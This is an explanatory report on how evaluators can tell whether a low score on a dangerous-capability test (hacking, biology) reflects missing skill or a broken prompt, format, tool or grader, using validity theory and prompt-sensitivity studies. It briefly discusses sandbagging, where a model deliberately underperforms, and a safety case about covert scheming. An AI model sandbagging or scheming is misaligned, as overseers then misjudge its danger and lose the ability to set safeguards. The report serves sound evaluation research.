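# Telling missing capability from interface failure in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

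## What a failed test of a dangerous capability can mean

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. When a model scores low, evaluators often make an inability finding, which means they conclude that the model lacks the capability. That conclusion may be right, but a model can also score low because the prompt was ambiguous, the test software broke or the model declined the task. In those cases, the score is weak evidence of what the model could do under other conditions.

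Companies choose safeguards partly based on findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three new models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, reports that none of them reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and matches the safeguards to those results. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra placed a model at the company's Critical level in cybersecurity for the first time. Developers can no longer find the strongest models incapable of dangerous hacking, but they still rely on inability findings for other risks and for weaker models.

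The reasoning is easiest to inspect in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for hacking, built on an inability argument of the form "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The argument starts with a risk model, such as a technical non-expert who, with the AI's help, attacks critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The researchers then choose proxy tasks, mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, and compare the model's score with an apprentice's. A low score is evidence that the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities only if the tasks and test conditions represent real attacks. The template lists that assumption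 as a separate claim that needs its own support, and most disputes about low scores are about this claim.

The model is the trained network. It takes in text and produces text, but cannot run a program or open a file on its own. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness" and defines an agent as a language model plus its harness. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that the scaffold treats as a request to do something, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps.

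A hypothetical Model X attempts 100 hacking exercises through a command-line interface. It writes commands, and the scaffold runs them and returns the text that a terminal would show. Model X solves 20 exercises. Its developer wants to report that Model X is poor at hacking, and whether the results support that claim depends on why the model failed the other 80.

### Competing explanations of a failed task

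Model X may lack the skill. In that case, it read the vulnerable program, did not find the flaw, and would not have found it with any other wording or tools.

Model X may also have failed because the format or the prompt misled it. It may have found the flaw but wrapped its command in the wrong markup, so the scaffold ignored it, or put the hidden string inside a sentence when the grader accepted only the bare string. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because unlucky generation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused the failure.

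Tools and test software also break. A practice server times out, or a command returns nothing. An interface failure is one caused by the prompt, the answer format, the tools or the test software rather than by a lack of the tested skill. These failures can be hard to spot. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, software screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. The coding tool that some evaluators used recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so anyone who didn't check the logs scored Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

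A model can also fail a test by refusing, since developers train models to decline harmful requests. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. One remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 on a test of running an online influence campaign. The released model refused, while the helpful-only version fell well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own. Only the helpful-only result is evidence that the model lacked the capability. With a later model, Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, though the company considered the test saturated. Evaluators could not have distinguished these two cases from a released model's refusals. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, therefore reports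 knowledge, refusal and harm as separate results that should not be added together.

Last, the model may have sandbagged, meaning it performed below its ability, either deliberately or because someone trained it to. Evaluators can't tell sandbagging from missing skill by the score alone.

The 80 failures need not share one cause, and a bad interface can even make an agent look safer. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate phones. When the researchers removed the screenshots that the agents relied on in a set of 200 cases, the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average, and the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Unsafe actions fell because the agents could not see the screen, not because they had become more cautious. The study's measure of "nothing useful" combines problems with perception, familiarity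 with the apps and output formatting, so it shows that something other than caution was at work but not what it was.

### Target skills and access skills

The target skill is the skill a test is meant to measure. An access skill is one the test-taker needs to take the test but that the test isn't meant to measure. For Model X, the target skill is finding and exploiting security flaws. The access skills include writing commands in the required format, working with terminal output that the scaffold cuts short, and submitting the hidden string in the format the grader expects. When weak access skills lower scores, testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant difficulty.

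Whether a failure counts as missing capability or interface failure depends on the claim being tested. If the claim concerns an AI agent that attacks systems by itself, skill with a terminal is arguably part of the capability, because real attackers use command lines. If the claim is that the model gives no useful help to a human hacker, terminal skill is only part of the interface, because the human can type the commands. Evaluators have to decide which skills count as part of the capability before they see the score, or they will be tempted to choose whichever answer suits them.

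*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, puts a related idea into numbers. The researchers list the prerequisites of a task and measure the probability of success under three conditions:

- natural capability = P(success | no prerequisites supplied)
- intrinsic capability = P(success | correct prerequisites supplied)
- resilience capability = P(success | false prerequisites supplied)

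If the first number is low and the second high, the prerequisites account for much of the failure. If both are low, the trouble probably lies in the task itself. Comparing the third number with the first shows whether false prerequisites mislead the model. The method covers only prerequisites that the researchers thought to list. It could also overstate the model's ability if applied carelessly to hacking, because telling Model X which file contains the flaw gives it part of the skill being tested.

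### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have worked on this problem for decades. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparing people with machines requires the same distinction. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday", or lose the thread of a sentence with too many nested clauses, and still know the grammar. But someone who speaks only English cannot follow Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

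To tell a missing capability from an interface failure, researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Firestone gives one example in which the failure disappeared and one in which it remained. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did have some understanding that things fall. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

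A person can pass a test without the relevant knowledge by cheating, or fail despite having it because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers are quick to doubt a language model's success, which might come from memorised answers, but seldom doubt its failure. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure on a test of some competence always shows that the competence is absent.

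Work by Hu and Frank illustrates how a model can fail a test of a skill it has. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask it to answer 1 or 2 for the better sentence. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often finds better grammar in the same model, because the first also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly. Such auxiliary task demands are close to what this report calls access skills. Lampinen revisited an earlier study in which people had beaten language models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. Once Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Obstacles can also lie outside the task's wording. For example, some models solve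 a hard mathematics problem only when they may write more than a little reasoning before they answer.

Millière and Rathkopf describe the neglect as one-sided but offer no count of papers to show it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes people taking good scores as proof of competence as well as bad scores as proof of its absence. The two sources agree about bad scores. In safety testing, failures matter more than successes, because a failure is the reassuring result and the one a developer has least reason to question.

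### Would it succeed if it tried?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, but leaves open what "can" means. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed that a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a scaffold, under which it reliably succeeds over many examples when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts their separation between the thing under test (the network and its version) and its operating context (settings, tools and computing budget).

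In the sense used here, a model tries to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has an inner life. An evaluator can check this by changing the input. The answer should change if 23 is replaced with 24, but not if "+" is replaced with "plus". The evaluator runs many examples under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and looks at the success rate among the rest.

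This account handles refusals well, since a refusal is not an attempt and isn't counted. If the model refuses nearly everything, though, few attempts remain and the evidence is thin. The account also shows how strong a claim of inability is. One set of conditions under which the model succeeds is enough to establish an ability, but inability means that no such set exists, and nobody can try them all. Sandbagging is harder for the account to handle. If Model X wrote plausible exploits that were sensibly adapted to each exercise but each contained a subtle mistake, the outputs would pass the check for trying.

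Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, is a harder case for the account. Suppose Model X fails an exercise under every prompt and scaffold that anyone tries, then solves it after fine-tuning. Did it have the capability before fine-tuning? Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they treat the fine-tuned network as a different model and attribute the success to that model. They add that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original model had the capability.

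The amount of training seems an incomplete guide to whether a model already had a skill, because the content of the training matters too. If the examples were harmless tasks in the required command format and the hacking score rose, the model could probably already hack and only needed to learn the format. If the examples were worked exploits, the training may have taught it to hack. The original model's success rate also helps distinguish these cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model has effectively no chance of solving from tasks it solves reliably, with an unstable region in between. A rise from one success in fifty attempts to nine in ten looks like training sharpened an existing skill. A rise from no successes in thousands of attempts looks more like a new skill, unless a formatting error had been spoiling every attempt.

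### As shipped, in skilled hands, or retrained

People who argue over a low score are often asking different questions about it. For a safety decision, who can fine-tune the model may matter more than the philosophical question of whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates one.

A test can measure what the model does as shipped, with its refusals, filters and standard tools in place. In such a test, a working filter is a real limit. Anthropic released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. A low hacking score for Fable 5 describes the public product but is only weak evidence about what the underlying model can do.

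Another question is what a skilled user could get from the model. Such a user cannot alter the network but can rewrite the prompt, build a better scaffold, pay for more computation and look for ways around refusals. To answer this question, evaluators have to put comparable effort into elicitation, the work done after a model's main training to bring out its best performance. If Model X failed because it formatted commands badly, its failure does not protect against a user who can spend an afternoon writing a scaffold that tolerates those errors.

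An employee can retrain the model, as can a thief who has copied the parameters, or anyone once the developer publishes them. Refusals offer little protection against these people, since fine-tuning easily removes refusals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No amount of testing with prompts alone could support that claim.

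It is not always clear which question a published finding answers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also included its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

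### What each mistake costs

An evaluator can miss a capability the model has or report one it lacks. A developer that misses one may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively withdraw an openly published model, because others can copy and redistribute it. The mistake matters less if other measures protect the public. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind argument to rest mainly on control measures. Many objections that would defeat an argument based on inability alone then carry less weight, and according to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability part.

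Reporting a capability that a model lacks wastes money and time, and it blocks legitimate work, as when a security researcher's harmless questions trip a filter. Developers sometimes knowingly accept these drawbacks. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High capability in biology and chemistry, and switched on the matching safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. When the potential harm is that severe, this seems like the better mistake to risk. But if developers always assumed that a capability was present, testing would be pointless, because they could never clear a model on the basis of a low score.

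Model X's developer faces the same choice. If most of the 80 failures were formatting errors and the developer reports that the model is bad at hacking, it may release a capable hacker without safeguards. If the flaws were too hard for the model and the developer blames the interface, it will restrict a model that poses little danger and spend months repairing a test that worked.

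## Validity theory: when a low score supports a claim of low capability

Schools and employers faced the problem seen with Model X long before AI companies did. A pupil who scores low on a science test may not know the science, or may have had trouble reading the questions. Psychologists and testing specialists developed validity theory to decide when a score supports a conclusion about the test-taker.

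*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with constructs, which are qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Hacking ability is also a construct, because evaluators see only commands and solved exercises and have to infer the ability from them. Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive, in one sense, to ask whether a complex test is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support some inferences but not others.

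Testing specialists now widely accept this view. Three American professional bodies jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. One of them, NCME, calls it the gold standard for guidance on testing on its web page *Testing Standards*. According to the Standards, it is a mistake to use the phrase "the validity of the test" without qualification, and each interpretation and use of test scores needs evidence. Model X's score of 20 exercises out of 100 is good evidence that it does worse on these exercises than a model that solved 60 in the same set-up, but much weaker evidence that Model X could not help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

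Cronbach and Meehl also considered what to do when a result contradicts expectations. Suppose Model X writes excellent software, so its developer expects it to hack well, but it scores low on a test meant to measure hacking. The low score could mean that the test does not measure hacking, that skill at writing software does not carry over to hacking, or that something went wrong in the run. If a specific fault in the procedure looks likely, Cronbach and Meehl advise the investigator to run a proper study and report nothing in the meantime. They add that nobody has grounds to base final decisions on the test until the evidence is in.

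### Tests that leave something out or measure something extra

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two threats to the meaning of a score. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick held that every test has both problems to some degree.

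Irrelevant variance can make scores too low through construct-irrelevant difficulty, such as heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge. It can also make them too high through construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know well, or a hacking test uses an exercise whose solution the model memorised in training.

Underrepresentation can also lead to a false finding of inability. If all 100 exercises involve websites and Model X's strength is tricking employees into revealing passwords, the exercises barely measure the most dangerous thing it can do. Public benchmarks have similar gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development,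 so even the lowest score on those benchmarks could not show that a model lacks these capabilities.

### From a performance to a decision

The testing theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers write out their reasoning as a chain, from the performance to the decision, and then look for evidence on each link. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, describes the usual stages. In scoring, the tester assumes that the score an observer recorded accurately reflects the performance. In generalisation, the tester combines several scores and assumes that the total reflects how the test-taker would do in the test setting generally. In extrapolation, the tester assumes that performance in the test reflects performance in real life. Finally, the tester treats that performance as a good enough basis for a decision.

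*The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) points out that Kane meant these four inferences as examples, not a checklist. Language testers routinely add others, including an explanation inference, which attributes the scores to the skill the test was built to measure. A finding of inability needs this inference because, without it, an evaluator could check the grading, add more exercises and compare them with real attacks without ever asking why the model failed.

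Raymond and colleagues lay out each link using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A datum supports a claim through a warrant, a general statement that connects the two, and a rebuttal states when the warrant does not hold. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born there generally are, and the rebuttal is that he may since have become an American citizen. The claim at one link is the datum for the next.

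Suppose Model X's developer wants to conclude that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own and needs no extra safeguards. The developer would argue as follows.

| Step | Claim | Assumption | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Model X failed 80 of 100 exercises | The grader accepts every correct solution and the test software worked | A correct string that the grader rejected; a server that timed out; answers that came from a different model |
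| Generalisation | Model X would fail most exercises of this kind | The exercises are a fair sample and Model X had enough attempts | A much higher score on new exercises or with more attempts |
| Explanation | Model X failed because it lacks hacking skill | Model X could use the interface and tried to succeed | A higher score after a change that only removes a barrier; failure on harmless tasks with the same interface; signs of refusal or sandbagging |
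| Extrapolation | Model X would fail at real attacks | The exercises cover what real attacks need, and attackers could not get more out of the model | A successful attack of a kind the test left out; a higher score with a better scaffold or after fine-tuning |
| Decision | Model X needs no extra safeguards | The threshold for safeguards is low enough, and the finding will stay true while people use the model | Serious harm from a model below the threshold; new tools that improve the model after release |

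Strong evidence for one link in a validity argument does not make up for weak evidence elsewhere. Regrading every answer by hand secures the scoring step but doesn't show whether the exercises resemble real attacks. As a rough heuristic, Caban estimates the combined loss by multiplying the fractions of valid signal that each step keeps. If an evaluation keeps 70% when someone generates the tasks, 80% when software simulates the users and 75% when software grades the results, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% survives. No one has measured all three fractions for the benchmarks that Caban examined.

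### Why a success can prove more than a failure

The explanation step is especially hard to defend for a negative claim, and a little probability shows why. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe several theories of capability that AI evaluators could borrow from educational testing. One, the cognitive diagnostic model, treats capability as a list of separate skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. In one version, an item requires every skill on its list:

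- P(success | all required skills present) = 1 − slip
- P(success | any required skill missing) = guess

The slip probability is the chance of failing despite having all the skills, and the guess probability is the chance of succeeding without them.

Suppose 15 of Model X's 80 failures are on exercises that require it to attack a compiled program through an interactive debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that the user can inspect its memory. Model X solved none of the exercises of this type. They need a target skill, exploiting the flaw, and an access skill, working the debugger through the scaffold. Let the evaluator start with a 50% chance that Model X has the target skill and, independently, an 80% chance that it has the access skill. Let the slip probability be 0.1 and the guess probability 0.01. Under these invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that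 Model X has the target skill:

- after one success, about 99%
- after one failure, about 22%
- after 15 failures, about 17%

Further failures would barely change the last figure. A model that can hack but cannot work the debugger fails every one of these exercises, just as a model that cannot hack does. If *p* is the starting chance of the target skill and *t* the starting chance of the access skill, repeated failures can bring the chance of the target skill down only to

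*p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)]

which is one in six here. Better evidence about the access skill does much more than extra hacking exercises. Suppose the evaluator runs control tasks, which are harmless tasks that use the same debugger but need no hacking, and the results raise *t* from 80% to 99%. The lower limit then falls to about 1%.

A success is strong evidence only if the guess probability is small. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in a benchmark. With a guess probability of 0.38, one success would raise the chance that Model X has the target skill from 50% to only about 68%. Evaluators therefore have to rule out memorised solutions, leaked answers and faulty graders. One success then establishes that the model can do the task under those conditions, but not that it can do it reliably.

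Real skills come in degrees and tend to go together, so the percentages are only illustrative. The formula also leaves out sandbagging. A model that fails on purpose can fail any number of exercises, so sandbagging would have much the same effect as a missing access skill.

### Arguments and causes

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity more simply: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study the processes that connect the attribute to the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. Supporters of this causal view complain that Kane's approach would let testers defend any interpretation of a score with any kind of evidence. Kane has resisted building validity on causal theories because causal inference is difficult.

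Under Kane's approach, Model X's evaluator writes out an argument like the one in the table and gathers any relevant evidence on each assumption, including expert opinion on whether the exercises resemble real attacks. Under the causal account, the evaluator has to specify what hacking ability is and show that this ability affects the score.

Psychologists can rarely change an ability to see whether the test score changes too. Cronbach and Meehl mention a drastic exception, in which brain surgery disrupted patients' performance on a maze test but left their scores on conventional verbal tests intact. The maze test's inventor, Porteus, took this as evidence that his test was the better measure of planning. AI evaluators can run such experiments more easily, by training one copy of a model on hacking and leaving another alone. If experts who read the two copies' attack plans see a clear difference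 in skill, but both copies get the same score, the test is not measuring that skill.

The causal account also shows why a test might work for one model and not for another. Better hackers solve more exercises only if they can operate the debugger, since models that cannot operate it all score close to zero, whatever their hacking skill. Evidence that the test ranks other models correctly therefore does not establish that Model X's low score reflects weak hacking skill. The causal standard seems better for the explanation step, because meeting it requires the evaluator to check that skill affects the score of the model being tested. It does not help with the decision step, because even a perfect measure of hacking skill does not determine how much skill is too much.

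### Is skill with tools part of the danger?

Before evaluators can remove irrelevant difficulty, they have to decide which skills are irrelevant, and that depends on what the test is meant to measure. Messick called this a "tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas might count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But America's National Council of Teachers of Mathematics described a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes both knowledge and communication.

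Suppose a test of chemical knowledge requires a model to submit its answers through a molecule-drawing program, and the concern is that the model could tell a novice how to make a chemical weapon. The novice does not need the drawing program, so a model that knows the chemistry but cannot use the program will score too low. Helping a novice also requires explaining a procedure clearly enough for a beginner to follow, which a test of chemical knowledge does not measure. A model could know a great deal of chemistry but explain it poorly.

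In a test of autonomous hacking, by contrast, skill with a terminal is arguably part of the capability. Messick's comments on prediction support this view. He wrote that if testers only want to predict performance on a job that requires reading, reading skill is a relevant influence on the score. By the same reasoning, a model that cannot operate a computer will fail to hack one on its own, and a test that records this failure is working properly.

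The capability includes general skill at working through tools, but not familiarity with the conventions of one scaffold, such as its markup or the length at which it cuts off output, because attackers choose their own scaffolds. A workable rule is to count a demand of the interface as part of the capability only if the attacker in the risk model could not avoid it. For example, someone who breaks into computers has to interpret error messages but can easily avoid a particular style of markup.

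The interactive debugger is a harder case. An attack on a compiled program usually requires a way to inspect memory, but not necessarily an interactive one. If Model X fails only when it has to use the debugger, the evaluator should probably report that it could not attack compiled programs through this interface and that its skill at exploiting the flaws is unknown. The finding about the interface could become outdated as soon as someone gives the model a simpler tool.

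School testers have a similar dispute over which accommodations change what a test measures. Sireci (2008), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, notes that needing to see the page is clearly an irrelevant difficulty for a blind student taking a mathematics exam. Reading aloud is more controversial in a reading test, because the test may then measure listening comprehension. Sireci concluded that reading aloud probably does change what a reading test measures, while extra time may be appropriate. The same problem arises in a hacking test when a person types the model's commands. The test then better measures what the model knows about security flaws, but it is no longer a valid measure of autonomous hacking.

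### What researchers have found in AI tests

For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), the largest review of validity in AI testing, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. The experts found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, it is hard to tell whether a model found incapable is really below a threshold or just had an unlucky run.

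Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. Caban also cites a study that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries on retail tasks. The simulations understated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. If this pattern holds in tests of dangerous capabilities, scores will be too low on hard tasks, where a failure is most reassuring. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

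Cronbach and Meehl doubted that testers could often find an exact figure for construct validity, but they showed how to set bounds on it. Suppose testers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test correlate at 0.40 with scores on an arithmetic test. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does draw on creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share is 0.60² = 36%, which puts that share between 36% and 84%.

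This method does not transfer easily to AI models, because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Scores for hacking and for terminal use could rise together with model size even if neither skill contaminated the measure of the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, addresses this problem by combining two existing approaches. Psychologists use latent factor models to infer human abilities from patterns in test scores, but when applied to AI benchmarks, this approach often extracts stand-ins for model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size but ignore measurement error. In Kearns's combined model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted the data better than latent factor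 models did, by measures that reward simplicity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than scaling laws did.

An evaluator could use a model of this kind to predict Model X's hacking score from its size and its other results. A score far below the prediction would be a reason to look for an interface failure, but it would not prove one, because the developer might have removed material about hacking from the training data. Kearns worked with general benchmarks, and it is unclear how well the method would work on the smaller, more specialised tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities.

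### The objection that capability is not one stable trait

All of these methods seem to assume that a model has some fixed amount of hacking ability for a test to find. Jo and Wilson give reasons to doubt this. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. That is a reasonable approximation for people, but an AI model's score can shift systematically when the wording, settings or context change. Jo and Wilson therefore write the score on item *i* as

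φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the underlying capability on that item, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as the randomness of the output, g(c) the effect of context such as the system prompt, and εᵢ random error. If the evaluator repeats the test with the same prompt, only the random error averages out.

An inability finding can survive this objection because it does not need a single trait called hacking ability. The evaluator can limit the claim to specific skills the model lacks, or to a stated set of tasks it fails under stated conditions. Kane's approach easily accommodates such limited claims. The causal account has more trouble because it requires the attribute to exist, but an evaluator could use narrower attributes, such as the ability to recognise one type of flaw. Jo and Wilson respond to the objection by making the theory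 of capability explicit. In their examples, capability is what remains after averaging over the natural ways of wording a question, assuming the effects of wording cancel out. They applied different theories to the same benchmark results and got systematically different interpretations.

Averaging over wordings helps predict how a model will serve ordinary users, but it can hide a danger, because attackers look for the wording that works best. Suppose Model X solves an exercise every time with one of 50 natural wordings and never with the other 49. Its average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds the right wording succeeds every time. An evaluator who tried five of the 50 at random would have a 90% chance of missing the wording that works.

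## How much formats, prompts and tools change scores

The model with one working phrase in 50 is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how much real models' scores change when one part of the interface varies and the model and the content of the task stay fixed. The model's skill stays the same between runs, so any difference in score comes from the interface or from chance.

### Wording and layout

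In the best-known early study, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed the layout of test questions, such as the spacing, separators and capital letters, but not the content. According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), scores for Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts. GPT-3.5's largest spread was 56 points, but its median spread across 53 tasks was only 6.4, so the large figures describe extreme cases.

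In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples evaluators often put before the real question. They tried 30 separators on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On three small open models, scores with the best and worst separators were 18 to 29 points apart, and the researchers could rank any of the models first by choosing the right separator. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so an evaluator who used the question mark would have concluded that GPT-4o knew almost nothing. The question mark was an outlier, though, since GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30 separators.

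Newer models' scores are steadier, but not under every kind of change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and recorded the worst result for each type of change. Typos, stray spaces and similar damage lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Extra quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt lowered each model's score by less than 2 points, but lowered that of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better at higher settings. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

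Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is the version of the prompt, then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second reflects how often the model's answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the prompt changes. A question the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second term, while one it gets right in half the versions adds the maximum of 0.25 to the average. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so these shares include some random variation.

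### Reading the answer

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions checked which option the model assigned the highest probability. In the alternative, another AI model read the written answer and decided whether it matched the key. Google's Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the conventional method, but its scores had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point with the alternative. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means identical rankings).

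Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but their own check with human graders supports a weaker claim. For 73% of the questions in that check, the template never changed whether the answer was correct, but this was true of only 52% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Tests of dangerous capabilities probably resemble GPQA more than school science. The templates were also mostly paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues found to be a mild change for most models.

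Scores can also be wrong because of parsing, the step in which software extracts the answer from the model's text. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five prompt formats on four models and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the software could parse the answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) initially used a grader that took the first letter it found as the answer, which misjudged models that wrote long answers. The error was 26 points for Llama 4 Maverick and averaged 5 points across the models. Chen corrected the grader and regraded the stored outputs. This is one of the easiest checks for an interface failure because no model has to be run again.

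AI judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reworded the instructions to two small judges that compared pairs of answers. One judge kept its preferred answer on eight questions out of ten, and the other on seven. The problem may be smaller in capability tests, because choosing the better of two answers depends more on taste than checking an answer against a key does. An evaluator who switches to an AI judge still has to test the judge.

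### Choosing an answer or producing one

Chen also removed the answer options from the GPQA Diamond questions and had a panel of five AI judges grade the models' free responses. Across 11 models, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's from 91% to 77%.

Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. An average score of 66% then implies that the models could answer about 55% without guessing, which is close to the 51% that Chen observed. For the best model, the same correction only lowers 91% to 88%, so guessing explains little of its fall to 77%. That model probably used the options in some other way, such as ruling out implausible ones.

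In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models showed a similar gap on calculations, scoring 30 to 45 points higher when they picked the answer from a list than when they computed it. Correcting for guessing and faulty answer keys reduced the gap to 12 to 27 points.

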